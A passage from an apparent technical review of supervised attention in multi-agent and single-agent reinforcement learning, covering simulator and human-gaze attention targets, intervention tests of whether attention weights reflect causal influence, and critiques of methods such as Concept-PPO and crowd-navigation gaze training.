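*Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (2026) reports a collapse of this kind. The model could minimize a penalty on attention outside the signer's hands and face by putting all its attention on a few image patches, and the supervised layers ended up receiving little visual information. Translation quality on one measure fell slightly, from 36.82 without attention supervision to 36.47 with the penalty. A KL loss with a target spread over the hands and face raised it to 42.21.

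The multiplication loss has a similar weakness, because when B and C have equal targets, it depends only on their total weight. Reverse KL also penalizes a missing teammate fairly lightly. If the target is (0, 0.5, 0.5), putting all the weight on B gives a reverse KL of 0.69, whereas forward KL would be infinite.

An even split prevents this collapse but makes the policy less transparent. Someone who sees equal weights on B and C might conclude that the agent relies on them equally, when the weights are equal because of the designer's rule for writing targets.

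If a policy has several attention heads and the loss applies to their average, one head can put all its weight on B and another all its weight on C, and the average will still match the even target perfectly. Harvey and colleagues instead gave each head its own target, so that different heads could attend to separate regions of a scan.

The attention weights must add up to 1 even when no teammate matters. Liu and colleagues gave a word without a counterpart the alignment of its nearest aligned neighbour, but this method has no obvious equivalent in a team of cars. Harvey and colleagues call the problem open for scans that show no sign of disease. A designer could switch off the loss in these cases, or add an extra input that stands for "nobody".

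### Targets from the simulator

Targets can come from human judgement or estimates of causal influence, but a simulator is the easiest source because it has access to the full state at every step and can label millions of decisions. The policy needs the labels only during training, so the method fits centralised training with decentralised execution.

Supervised attentional message processing (SAMP), from 2018, appears to be the earliest method that supervises attention in a multi-agent system this way. Its developers were concerned that agents who receive many messages struggle to find the useful ones. Their basic method uses attention to weight each message by its relevance. SAMP also trains those weights directly towards an "interaction matrix" that the environment supplies.

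Such a matrix could have a row for each receiving agent and a column for each sender, with a 1 where the sender's message matters to the receiver and a 0 elsewhere. Dividing each row by its total would give that receiver's attention target. If there are five agents and agent 1 should listen to agents 3 and 4, its target would be 0.5 for each of those two and 0 for the rest.

According to the abstract of the SAMP paper, the method outperformed competing multi-agent methods in the predator-prey-toxin game, and supervision guided the attention weights correctly. The stated aim was to learn the correct interactions more efficiently. The abstract includes no scores and no claim that a person could use the weights to explain what an agent did.

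The gradients suggest why supervision might improve efficiency. If an agent receives 20 messages and attends to them equally, each has a weight of 0.05. The reward gradient on the score of the one useful message is then multiplied by 0.05, while the cross-entropy gradient on that score starts at −0.95. This advantage should grow with the number of messages, but it depends on the matrix being right.

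Benintendi and colleagues' agents also train on attention targets, but these are computed from the partner's attention rather than from simulator data about what matters. If the partner attends to one card now and to another two steps later, the target is about 0.55 for the first card and 0.45 for the second. An agent can match this target perfectly even if both agents attend to a card that is no better than the others, which is fine in a game where they only have to agree. An interaction matrix is a stronger claim because it specifies which messages ought to matter.

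A simulator can also have information that the agent cannot infer. Liu and colleagues faced a version of this problem because the program that supplied their alignments had access to the English word in question, while the network had to set its attention before producing that word. Similarly, a simulator may have the information that a lorry round the corner is about to pull out when the car's observations don't indicate it.

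Suppose that, in situations that look identical to the agent, B is the relevant teammate 60% of the time and C is relevant the other 40%. The weights that minimise the average cross-entropy are then 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. Someone reading these weights might think the agent was combining information from two relevant teammates, when only one was relevant each time and the agent couldn't tell which.

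## How to test whether an attention weight reflects influence on the action

Attention weights can match their target even if the agent doesn't act on the inputs it attends to. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to deliberately change an input (an intervention) and see what happens to the action. A teammate's causal influence is how much the agent's action probabilities change when the researcher alters or removes that teammate's input and holds the rest fixed. There are several ways to alter or remove an input, and they can give different results for which teammate mattered most.

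### Deleting a teammate from the weighted sum

The simplest intervention sets a teammate's contribution, $\alpha_j v_j$, to zero and leaves all the other weights and value vectors unchanged. For the braking car, teammates A, B and C have weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values 0.1, 2.0 and 0.5, so their contributions sum to 0.52. Zeroing A's contribution lowers the sum by 0.07, B's by 0.40 and C's by 0.05, which makes B the most important.

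A researcher can also remove the teammate before the softmax. The scores and value vectors of the others stay fixed, but their weights grow in proportion until they add up to 1 again. If $c$ is the original sum, it changes by

$$\frac{\alpha_j (c - v_j)}{1 - \alpha_j}$$

A matters most by this test. Removing it raises the sum by 0.98, because two-thirds of the car's attention then goes to B. Removing B lowers the sum by 0.37. Removing C raises it by only about 0.002, because C's value was close to the weighted average.

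Both calculations are correct. Zeroing A's weight measures what A added to the sum, while removing A also measures the effect of the attention that A drew away from B. A claim about a teammate's causal influence therefore means little unless the reader knows which intervention was used.

The sum is also only an intermediate value in computing the action. Suppose the car brakes with probability $1/(1 + e^{-10(z - 0.3)})$, where $z$ is the sum. With all three teammates present, this probability is 0.90.

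| Teammate | Change in sum, zeroing | Probability of braking | Change in sum, removal | Probability of braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.07 | 0.82 | +0.98 | over 0.99 |
| B | −0.40 | 0.14 | −0.37 | 0.18 |
| C | −0.05 | 0.85 | +0.002 | 0.90 |

Removing A changes the sum the most, but it only moves the car from probably braking to almost certainly braking. B is the teammate whose removal would probably have made the car drive on, whichever way the researcher deletes it. Measuring how much the action probabilities change, and in which direction, explains an action better than measuring the change inside the attention layer.

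The choice of measure also affects the result. The KL divergence between the original action probabilities and the new ones is 1.23 when B is missing and 0.87 when A is missing. This makes A look almost as important as B, because KL divergence is sensitive to the drop in the probability of driving on, from 0.1 to nearly zero.

### Changing what a teammate sends or does

To test whether an agent responds to what a teammate communicates, a researcher can replace the teammate's observation or message with a different one, holding fixed the agent's own observation, its memory and the other teammates' messages. Deletion shows only what happens without the teammate's contribution. The replacement may change both the teammate's key and its value vector, and a new key changes everyone's weight through the softmax. If B sent a message with the same score and value as C's, the car's weights would become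 0.78, 0.11 and 0.11, and the probability of braking would fall from 0.90 to 0.25.

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each could send messages to the other. In some cases an agent's messages gave information about its own next action ("positive signaling") without affecting the other agent (an effect they call "positive listening"). This test is needed because a high attention weight on an informative message doesn't establish that the message affects the receiver.

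Lowe and colleagues measure listening by swapping in each message the sender could have sent, weighted by how likely the sender was to choose it. They then calculate the mutual information between message and action, which is how much the message reduces uncertainty about what the receiver will do. They calculate it separately for each situation and then average the results, because pooling the situations first can hide real influence. Suppose one agent always announces its move truthfully, but the payoffs change at random every round, so the best reply to "left" is sometimes left and sometimes right. Pooled over many rounds, messages and replies look unrelated, even though the second agent responds to every message.

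A cruder test is to cut the communication channel and check whether reward drops. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) describes this test as inadequate. An agent might act quite differently without the messages and still earn the same reward.

The researcher can also change the teammate's action. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the influence of teammate *j* on agent *i* as

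$$D_{\text{KL}}\Big[\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i, a_j) \,\Big\|\, \sum_{a'_j} p(a'_j)\, \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i, a'_j)\Big]$$

Here $a_j$ is what the teammate did, and the $a'_j$ are all the actions it could have taken, each weighted by its probability. The agent's observation and memory, $h_i$, stay fixed. The formula compares the agent's action probabilities with what they would be on average if the agent didn't know what the teammate had done. If both act in the same time step, the teammate has to choose first so the agent can respond.

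A low influence score may mean only that the teammate did what it nearly always does. Suppose the car brakes with probability 0.9 when teammate B brakes and 0.3 when B doesn't. If B brakes half the time, the car's average braking probability is 0.6, and B's influence when it brakes is 0.23. If B brakes 99% of the time, its influence when it brakes is only 0.0002, although the car's braking probability would still drop to 0.3 if B didn't brake.

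Jaques and colleagues used this quantity as a reward to train agents to influence each other. When those agents communicated, an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Averaging attention weights over whole episodes could easily hide such rare moments. Jaques and colleagues also distinguish influence in one particular situation from a general effect across situations, and explaining why the car braked just now requires the first kind.

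### Is the explanation necessary, and is it sufficient?

*Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025) uses metrics from research on graph networks to score a whole set of attention weights at once, which testing teammates one at a time doesn't do. It applies these metrics to policies with graph attention, in teams of three to five agents that have to communicate to navigate or search.

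Let $F(G)$ be the policy's output on the full communication graph $G$. The attention weights define an explanation graph $G_S$, in which each edge has a strength of $\alpha$. In the complement, $G \setminus G_S$, the same edge has a strength of $1 - \alpha$. Then:

$$\text{Fid}_{+} = |F(G) - F(G \setminus G_S)|, \qquad \text{Fid}_{-} = |F(G) - F(G_S)|$$

Positive fidelity, on the left, measures necessity. It is high if the output changes a lot when the explanation is taken away. Negative fidelity measures sufficiency, and is low if the explanation alone reproduces the output. Subtracting negative from positive fidelity gives one number, "delta fidelity", which should be high. The last score is unfaithfulness:

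$$1 - \exp\left(-D_{\text{KL}}\big[F(G) \,\|\, F(G_S)\big]\right)$$

This score is 0 if the explanation alone gives the same action probabilities as the full graph, and it approaches 1 as the two sets of probabilities diverge. Kailas and colleagues average all four scores over time steps and episodes.

In the braking car example, if each edge's strength multiplies that teammate's contribution, the explanation keeps 0.7 of A's contribution, 0.2 of B's and 0.1 of C's, and the probability of braking falls to 0.16. With the complement, the probability is 0.70. A program might also rescale the resulting weights to add up to 1, which changes the scores considerably.

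| Score for the braking car | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Positive fidelity | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Negative fidelity | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Delta fidelity | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The weights score badly with either procedure, as they should, because they put attention on A when the braking depended on B. But comparing two policies means little unless both are scored with the same procedure.

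With supervised attention, these scores can also be almost perfect when the content of a message has no effect on the action. Suppose the loss has pushed the car's whole weight onto B. Without rescaling, the explanation graph leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so negative fidelity and unfaithfulness are both 0. The complement removes everything, and the probability of braking drops from nearly 1 to 0.05, which gives a positive fidelity of 0.95. But if B's value is the same whatever B does, replacing B's message would have no effect. Good fidelity scores should therefore come with a replacement test.

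### Why correlation with gradients is weaker evidence

A quicker check requires no interventions. A researcher can rank the inputs once by attention weight and once by the gradient of an action's score with respect to each input, then calculate how well the two rankings agree.

The formula may guarantee that attention weights and gradients give the same ranking. The gradient of the weighted sum with respect to $v_j$ is the attention weight $\alpha_j$, so the two rankings match whatever the values are. Taking gradients with respect to the teammates' observations avoids this, because those gradients include how each observation affects the keys and values.

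Even then, a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. When the car is almost certain to brake, the gradient of the braking probability is close to zero for every teammate, even though deleting one of them might stop the car from braking. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a study of single agents in video games, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also point out that gradient maps can highlight regions with no relevant objects. They instead blurred one region of the image at a time and measured how much the output of the network's last layer before the softmax changed.

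Rank correlation can be high even when the most influential teammate gets the least attention. Suppose ranking 20 teammates by gradient and by attention weight gives the same order, except that the teammate with the largest gradient has the smallest attention weight. Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs are in the same order, is still 0.8. A low correlation may also be misleading, because it may only reflect a different order among teammates that have little influence on the action.

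*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) likewise argues that ablation, meaning switching off part of a network, is stronger evidence than correlation. But it recommends ablating a whole attention head, which can show whether the head affects the output but not whether the head's largest weight is on the teammate that affects the output most.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

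*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) used interventions to test saliency maps, which are heatmaps of how much each part of an image matters to a network. The study covered single agents in video games, and none of the maps came from an attention layer, but the same method would work for a team in a simulator.

They first surveyed how researchers used such maps. In 11 papers they found 46 claims about agents, only three of which came with further experimental evidence. Nine claims rested on attention maps, and none of those came with further evidence.

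Atrey and colleagues then turned some plausible interpretations into falsifiable hypotheses. They changed the state of the game and let the game render it, so the agent still saw a normal screen. In Breakout, an agent's saliency map highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when they moved the bricks sideways. But it grew weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right, so it depended heavily on location.

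In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers, reset it repeatedly, froze it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Across the interventions, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency doesn't determine behaviour. The score may still have mattered, as the maps suggested, since the agent played worse when the score was wrong. But the maps couldn't show how the agent used it. Attention weights have the same limitation, since they leave out the value vectors.

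The third hypothesis came from watching the maps, which seemed to highlight enemies more when they were close. Across 1,000 frames, distance and saliency were only weakly correlated, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect. Someone reading heatmaps of teammates could make the same mistake. Moving B is an easy way to check a claim that the car attends to B because B is close.

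### Situations the agent never met in training

Many interventions create inputs that the agent would never encounter. Atrey and colleagues object to blurring and masking pixels because a network's response to an impossible image may reveal little about how it handles real ones. Zeroing a teammate's contribution has the same problem. If every value lay between 1 and 2, the weighted sum could never fall below 1 in training, but zeroing a teammate with a weight of 0.7 could reduce it to 0.3. Renormalising the remaining weights keeps the sum within the range of the remaining values, but the sum may still represent an unfamiliar team.

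A real message from another episode is realistic on its own but can contradict the agent's other inputs. For example, B may report that it has stopped while the car's own sensors show B moving. Changing the simulator's state avoids such contradictions but may change too much. Moving B to test its influence, for instance, also changes the gap between B and C. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention.

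Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, found that how important each agent in a team of language-model agents appears depends heavily on the choice of intervention. On a planning task, they measured how evenly importance was spread over the team, with 1 meaning perfectly evenly. In teams with a central coordinator, the figure was 0.58 when they removed agents and 0.93 when they kept each agent's role but replaced its underlying model. Removal mostly identified agents the team couldn't function without. They also tried having a language model predict how a team would do without a given agent, but this was a poor substitute for removing the agent, since the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases on this task.

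### Teammates that carry the same information

Suppose B and C both report the lorry round the corner. The car brakes with probability 0.9 if it gets at least one report, and 0.1 if it gets none. Deleting either report alone leaves the probability at 0.9, but deleting both lowers it to 0.1. Testing one teammate at a time would not reveal this influence.

The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with this by averaging a teammate's effect over all the orders in which the team could be assembled. B adds 0.8 to the probability of braking if it joins before C and nothing if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 0.4, as is C's. However, a team of ten has 1,024 possible subsets to test. Lu and colleagues found that deleting one agent at a time identified the key agents about as well as methods that test many subsets, with between a half and a twelfth of the computation. That is encouraging for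 large teams, but the agents they tested had specialised roles, and cars watching the same junction may have much more overlap.

Two teammates can also each have a Shapley value of 0.4 whether they have the same information or each add 0.4 independently. Deleting both at once and comparing the result with the single deletions would show which is the case. A supervised attention target based on single deletions could therefore give zero to both teammates that reported the lorry.

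### Influence that arrives later

A teammate can also affect an agent by changing their shared environment. Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two players who both have to reach a target. A locked cell blocks the second player's path to the left, so that player will probably move down. When the first player steps on a key, the lock opens, and the second player becomes much more likely to move left. The second player can respond to the open lock without attending to the first player at all.

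A test that holds the agent's observation fixed excludes this kind of influence. To include it, a researcher has to change the teammate's action and let the simulator continue. Selmonaj and colleagues do this one agent at a time, updating the state after each action and measuring how the other agents' action probabilities change. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) proposes simulating whole alternative episodes in which the other agents respond to the changed action. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023), a driving study, removes one vehicle from the scene and compares predictions of how another will behave, so its result depends on how good the predictions are.

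If the simulation continues after one input is changed, many other inputs change too. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), which concerns teams of language-model agents, proves a limit on how much removing an agent can distort the estimated reward at a later decision. The limit is the range of possible values at that decision multiplied by the shift in the distribution of observations. If no downstream agent observes the removed agent's message, both the shift and the distortion are zero.

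Attention weights at a single time step can't be expected to reflect all of this. If C brakes, B slows down in response, and the car then brakes because of B, a low weight on C correctly describes the car's last decision, even though the car would have kept driving if C had not braked. A test that replaces only C's current message will also miss the influence of an earlier warning from C that is still in the car's memory.

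## Attention targets taken from human judgement

A simulator can supply attention targets only if its designers can specify which inputs matter. Often they can't, but a person who does the task well may still be able to identify those inputs. Attention trained to match these human labels gives a plausible explanation of the policy's decisions, but not necessarily a faithful one.

### Gaze and marked objects

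One way to collect attention targets from people is to record where they look. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes the usual set-up, in which an eye tracker follows a person's gaze while they demonstrate the task.

The designer then has to turn gaze points into attention weights. In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of people operating a robot through its cameras, 300 times a second. They placed a small bell-shaped bump at each gaze point, added up the bumps over a short time window and scaled the values for all image patches to sum to 1. A KL loss then pulled the policy's attention over those patches towards this target. Across 18 real tasks, the average success rate rose from 48.1% to 58.6%, and real gaze worked better than generic targets not taken from a person. The robot learned by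 imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning.

People can also mark the relevant objects. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, did this with single agents that learned a taxi game and four Atari games. Every few episodes, a person watched a recent stretch of play, rated actions as good or bad, and marked the objects that mattered. An object detector and tracker turned these marks into bounding boxes.

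EXPAND, the method of Guan and colleagues, blurs everything outside the boxes a person has marked and penalises any resulting change in the agent's estimate of how good each action is. If a person marked teammate B for the braking car, EXPAND would blur A and C and train the agent to keep its estimate of braking the same. Supervised attention would instead raise B's attention weight. EXPAND uses the marks to train what the decision depends on, but it only teaches the agent to ignore unmarked objects. It can't guarantee that the agent uses the marked ones. Guan and colleagues report that the marks reduced the human feedback needed by over 30%.

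### Why nobody labels every frame

A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data, and the data change as its policy changes. In *Learning to Explain*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that annotators therefore can't choose in advance which frames to label. Labelling everything would also be repetitive, because successive frames barely differ. Ji, Li and colleagues trained their agents for 5 million time steps per game. A person labelling one frame per second for eight hours a day would need about 174 days to cover one agent's training in one game. In a team of five agents, each would need a separate target, so labelling would take about five times as long.

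They label a small collection of frames, train a network to predict the labels, and use it to label the rest. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) similarly uses synthetic gaze from a prediction network.

Predicted labels contain errors. Guo and colleagues trained networks to predict where expert Atari players look. On gaze data held back from training, the predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the real gaze, which is considered accurate in this field. But experts mostly reach good game states, while learning agents make many more mistakes and don't reach the late stages. A predictor trained on expert play could therefore be least reliable early in the agent's training, when the agent most needs help because its attention is furthest from the target.

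### How Concept-PPO learns from annotated screens

Concept-PPO trains single agents on Atari games. Ji and colleagues built it on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before the agent starts training, a network called the "attention guider" learns from annotated screens to predict a label for every image patch and every concept, such as "ball" or "player". The label is 1 if the agent should consider the patch and link it to that concept, and 0 otherwise.

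The policy first divides the screen into patches. For example, a screen of 210 by 160 pixels might give 336 patches of 10 by 10 pixels. The patches attend to one another, and the average attention that a patch receives becomes its mask value. The policy multiplies each patch's output by this value, which is meant to remove patches that don't matter. Each remaining patch then attends to the list of concepts. This produces a concept matrix with a row for each patch and a column for each concept, which users see as coloured patches on the screen.

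The loss trains both stages along with the policy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \psi\left(\lVert m - m^{*} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert A - A^{*} \rVert^2\right)$$

Here $m$ contains the mask values, $A$ is the concept matrix, and the starred versions are the guider's labels. The coefficient $\psi$ sets how much the explanation counts relative to reward, and $\lambda$ balances the explanation's two parts. The second part covers only unmasked patches, so that the many irrelevant patches don't dominate it.

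As printed, the mask can't match its labels. Its values are averages of softmax weights, so they add up to 1 over the whole screen, while the label is 1 for every relevant patch. If ten patches are relevant, the closest match gives each of them 0.1. The code may rescale the values.

Ji and colleagues compared the trained agents with ordinary PPO over five test episodes per game:

| Game | PPO | Concept-PPO |
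|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.6 ± 0.5 | 20.2 ± 0.8 |
| Seaquest | 438 ± 10 | 770 ± 18 |
| Space Invaders | 1,040 ± 24 | 1,232 ± 39 |
| Enduro | 218 ± 83 | 336 ± 90 |
| Assault | 2,852 ± 886 | 3,415 ± 1,167 |
| BattleZone | 17,000 ± 5,357 | 28,200 ± 5,004 |

Learning to match human labels didn't prevent these agents from playing well. Ji and colleagues credit the gains to attention guidance, which they think helps the agent ignore distractions. But Concept-PPO has a different actor network from the PPO agents, which used a plain image network followed by a single layer. To separate the two effects, they would have had to train the new network with $\psi = 0$. Five episodes also can't show how much the scores would vary between training runs, and the gain in Assault is smaller than the spread of either score.

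### Does the action depend on what the explanation shows?

Ji and colleagues argue that their explanations are faithful because the action follows directly from the concept matrix. In their equations, the probability of action $i$ on screen $x$ is

$$\Pr(i \mid x) = \operatorname{softmax}_i\Big(\sum_c \beta_{c,i}\, \gamma_c(x)\Big), \qquad \gamma_c(x) = \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{p} \alpha_{pc}$$

The number $\beta_{c,i}$ is the score of concept $c$ for action $i$. The network learns these scores during training, and they are the same for every screen. The attention from patch $p$ to concept $c$ is $\alpha_{pc}$, and its average over all $n_p$ patches is $\gamma_c$.

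The policy therefore receives only one average per concept from each screen. If the attention matched the labels exactly, each average would depend on how many patches the concept fills, but not on where they are. A ball in Pong that filled one patch would add 1/336 to its concept's average anywhere on the screen, so the policy would give the same action probabilities whether the ball was above or below the paddle.

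Concept-PPO scored 20.2 out of a possible 21 at Pong, which nobody can play well without using the ball's position. If the program follows the printed equations, the position must reach the action through deviations from the labels. For example, the ball's patch might give "ball" an attention weight of 0.99 when the ball is high and 0.95 when it is low, and large values of $\beta$ could turn that small difference into a different move. A user would see the patch coloured "ball" both times and would not see the difference that decided the action.

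Patches that the explanation treats as irrelevant could also carry information about the ball's position. The average includes all 336 patches, so if ten are relevant, the other 326 make up 97% of it, and the concept loss doesn't train them to match any label. Each patch's attention weights come from a softmax over the concepts, so they add up to 1 and can't all approach 0. This contradicts Ji and colleagues' first proposition, which says that a patch's attention to every concept approaches 0 as its mask value does. A fully masked patch would instead give equal weight to every concept, and the weights of a partly masked patch could still vary with the ball's position.

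Their second proposition, the formal claim of fidelity, is that if $\gamma_c$ falls while the other averages stay fixed, the policy's action distribution never gets closer to the one that concept $c$ would produce alone. The averages as printed add up to 1, so one can't fall by itself. The claim can also fail because of the softmax. Suppose "up" scores 1 higher than "down" under "ball" alone and 3 higher under "player" alone, and each concept has an average of 0.5. The policy then moves up with probability 0.88, compared with 0.73 for "ball" alone. Reducing the average for "ball" to 0 lowers the probability to 0.82, which is closer to 0.73. The proposition would hold if the policy averaged the concepts' action probabilities directly, but the printed formula averages scores and then applies a softmax.

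The implementation may differ from the equations. It might leave masked patches out of the average, for instance, or pass on position in some other way. To check whether the agent relies on deviations from the guider's labels, the researchers could replace the agent's concept matrix with the exact labels and let it play. If its score collapsed, the deviations must have carried information that the agent needed.

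### What the user study measured

Ji and colleagues recruited 30 native English speakers online to judge explanations for Pong, Space Invaders and BattleZone. Participants first chose the objects they considered most important in each game. They then watched videos of explanations and chose the objects the agent seemed to focus on. The comparison included saliency maps based on gradients, saliency maps based on perturbing the image, and an earlier agent with four attention heads.

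To measure agreement, the researchers took the objects that more than half the participants thought important and the objects that more than half thought the agent focused on. They divided the number of objects in both sets by the number in either. Applying this rule to the published percentages gives:

| Explanation | Pong | Space Invaders | BattleZone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |
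| Perturbation saliency | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Concept-PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Concept-PPO did best in the two more complicated games and tied with gradient saliency in Pong. It lost points in BattleZone because of the crosshair, which three-quarters of participants considered important. The crosshair was not among the concepts the agent had learned to focus on, and only 20% of participants thought the agent focused on it. The annotators and the participants evidently disagreed about what matters in the game, so whether an agent's attention counts as "human-aligned" depends on who supplies the labels.

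The design of the comparison also favours Concept-PPO. Participants had to choose the explanation that matched their own opinion and linked regions to predefined concepts, but the saliency maps don't link regions to concepts. Before answering, participants also saw a colour-coded list of the concepts that Concept-PPO's agent had learned to focus on, and the saliency maps have no such list. More than 70% preferred Concept-PPO's explanations in Pong and Space Invaders, and more than 80% did in BattleZone.

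On average, about 82% of participants agreed that the agent had recognised a given concept correctly, which is a good result for readability and plausibility. No question required participants to predict the agent's next move, and nobody tested whether changing an object in the game changed the agent's action.

### Gaze in a crowd

The closest example for scenes with several moving agents is a robot that moves through crowds. In *Robot Navigation in Crowds by Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked people to steer through a simulated crowd with a joystick while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The simulation replayed the paths of real pedestrians, and participants watched from above. Each pedestrian's target attention weight depended on how close they were to the participant's gaze, and the weights in each scene added up to 1. The study produced about 1,700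 labelled scenes.

A small graph network learned to predict these weights, and its predictions correlated with the human targets at 0.74. The attention weights of an earlier robot that had learned from reward correlated with the targets at 0.63, barely better than weights based only on distance, at 0.61.

Chen and colleagues then used the predicted weights in a second network, which estimates the value of the robot's situation. This network learned first by imitating a standard collision-avoidance program and then by reinforcement learning over 20,000 episodes. The robot chooses its moves by comparing their estimated outcomes, so the weights affect its actions. The gaze loss trains only the network that predicts the weights, and reward trains only the value network that uses them. Reward therefore can't move the weights away from their target, as it could if a supervision loss were added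 to the policy's own attention.

They tested four ways of setting the weights in five new scenes:

| Source of weights | Success rate | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|
| Human gaze | 0.735 | 11.2 s |
| Equal for everyone | 0.700 | 10.6 s |
| Attention from the earlier robot | 0.670 | 12.6 s |
| Distance | 0.665 | 11.5 s |

Gaze gave the highest success rate, but the robot with equal weights came second and was the fastest. Most of the advantage over equal weights came from two of the five scenes, where the success rate was 0.07 to 0.08 higher, while the difference in the other three was below 0.02. One of the two was the most crowded scene, with about 30 people in view. This fits the idea that selective attention matters mainly when there is too much to attend to.

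Chen and colleagues call interpretability an additional benefit but don't test it. A pedestrian with a weight of 0 can affect the value estimate only by changing other people's weights, so a very low weight is informative. A high weight is harder to interpret. In one scene, the person steering the robot avoided two pedestrians and followed a third, and all three received large predicted weights, so the weights alone couldn't show whom the robot was avoiding and whom it was following.

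Only the robot learns in this study, while the pedestrians follow recorded paths. In a team of learning agents, a person can record gaze for only one agent's task at a time. A person watching from above may also look at a teammate that the agent can't observe, so gaze targets can have the same problem as simulator targets.

### Labels for driving

People do not always look at what is most important. Biswas, Gideon and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance*, used videos of 60 real episodes in which a car had warned its driver of a possible collision. An observer marked the most important other vehicle, usually the one in front, and then marked when the driver was attending to it. The driver was distracted in 32 of the episodes.

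A distracted driver's gaze would be a poor attention target, because it would teach the car to neglect the same vehicle the driver neglected. The observer's label for the important vehicle avoids this problem. Biswas and colleagues used the labels to improve collision warnings, assuming that a driver who looks away expects the other vehicle to keep its last observed speed. The system gave 73% of necessary warnings, up from 40%, but it also gave more unnecessary ones. The study did not use reinforcement learning or a loss on attention.

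*FocusDrive* (Liu, Ke and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to name an important object before it plans how to drive. Automatic screening proposed scenes and objects, and a single annotator then chose the final object and marked its location. The labels cover 13.1% of the training scenes, and 84% of the marked objects are vehicles. The model learns to write a short description of the object, point to an image patch, and then produce a plan and a path. It learns first from examples and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the quality of the path.

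FocusDrive scored 88.9 before reinforcement learning and 91.1 after it on a measure that combines safety, comfort and progress. A version that reasoned only in text scored 87.6 and 90.2. The label trains a statement that the model produces, not its attention weights, so this is not supervised attention either.

The statement could still mislead a reader. The reward depends only on the path, so a completion that names the wrong object gets the same reward as one that names the right object if their paths are equally good. A limit on how far the model can depart from its earlier behaviour may keep the named objects sensible, but it can't make the path depend on them. Researchers could test for that dependence by making the model point to a different car and checking whether its path changes.

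The work with human labels differs a good deal in what the labels train:

| Work | Human label | What the label trains | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Annotated screens | Attention in the actor | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Gaze | Weights used by the value network | Yes |
| Guan and colleagues | Marked objects, ratings | Action values | Yes |
| Pani and colleagues | Gaze | Attention in the policy | No |
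| FocusDrive | Marked object | A written reference to the object | In its final stage |
| Biswas and colleagues | Important vehicle, driver's attention | Nothing; the labels adjust and test warnings | No |

None of them trains a team of agents.

### When the agent solves the task differently

Human targets make most sense if a good agent needs the same information that people look at. Guo and colleagues compared the saliency maps of PPO agents in six Atari games with predictions of where expert players would look. The average correlation rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after. Over the course of training, this similarity correlated with the agents' game scores at 0.81 on average. Guo and colleagues suggest that encouraging human-like attention early in training could help agents learn. This is plausible, but training improves both similarity and score, so the correlation doesn't show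 that one causes the other.

A correlation of 0.32 is also fairly low, especially since agents trained from different random starting points had maps that correlated at 0.92 with each other. The agents consistently relied on things that people didn't look at. Some of the gap comes from comparing different measures, because saliency shows how much the network's output changes when a region is blurred, while gaze shows where the eyes point. Errors in the gaze predictions probably explain some of it too.

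But some of the difference reflects how people and agents solve the task. People keep things in memory and only glance at them now and then. The discount factor, which sets the weight on future reward, also changes what an agent attends to. In Breakout, agents with a discount factor of 0.9 attended mostly to the ball, as people do, while agents with a factor of 0.9999 attended to the display of remaining lives. In the underwater game Seaquest, agents with higher discount factors attended more to the oxygen bar, which matters eventually but is rarely urgent.

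An attention target taken from human gaze that gives the oxygen bar zero weight would push the agent to stop attending to it, even though an agent without a person's memory may need to check it often. The agent would then probably play worse, unless the information could still reach the action by another route. In that case, it might play just as well while its attention weights left out something it relied on.

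Guo and colleagues therefore recommend a loss that encourages agents to attend where people look without penalising attention elsewhere. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) uses a coverage-based loss of this kind for agents that learn from demonstrations. Coverage is harder to apply to softmax weights, because cross-entropy with all the target on B would keep pushing the car's weight on B towards 1. A designer could instead apply the penalty only while B has less than, say, half the weight, and let the car learn from reward how to divide the rest. The weights would then be less concentrated on B, but they could still show that the car also relies on A or C.

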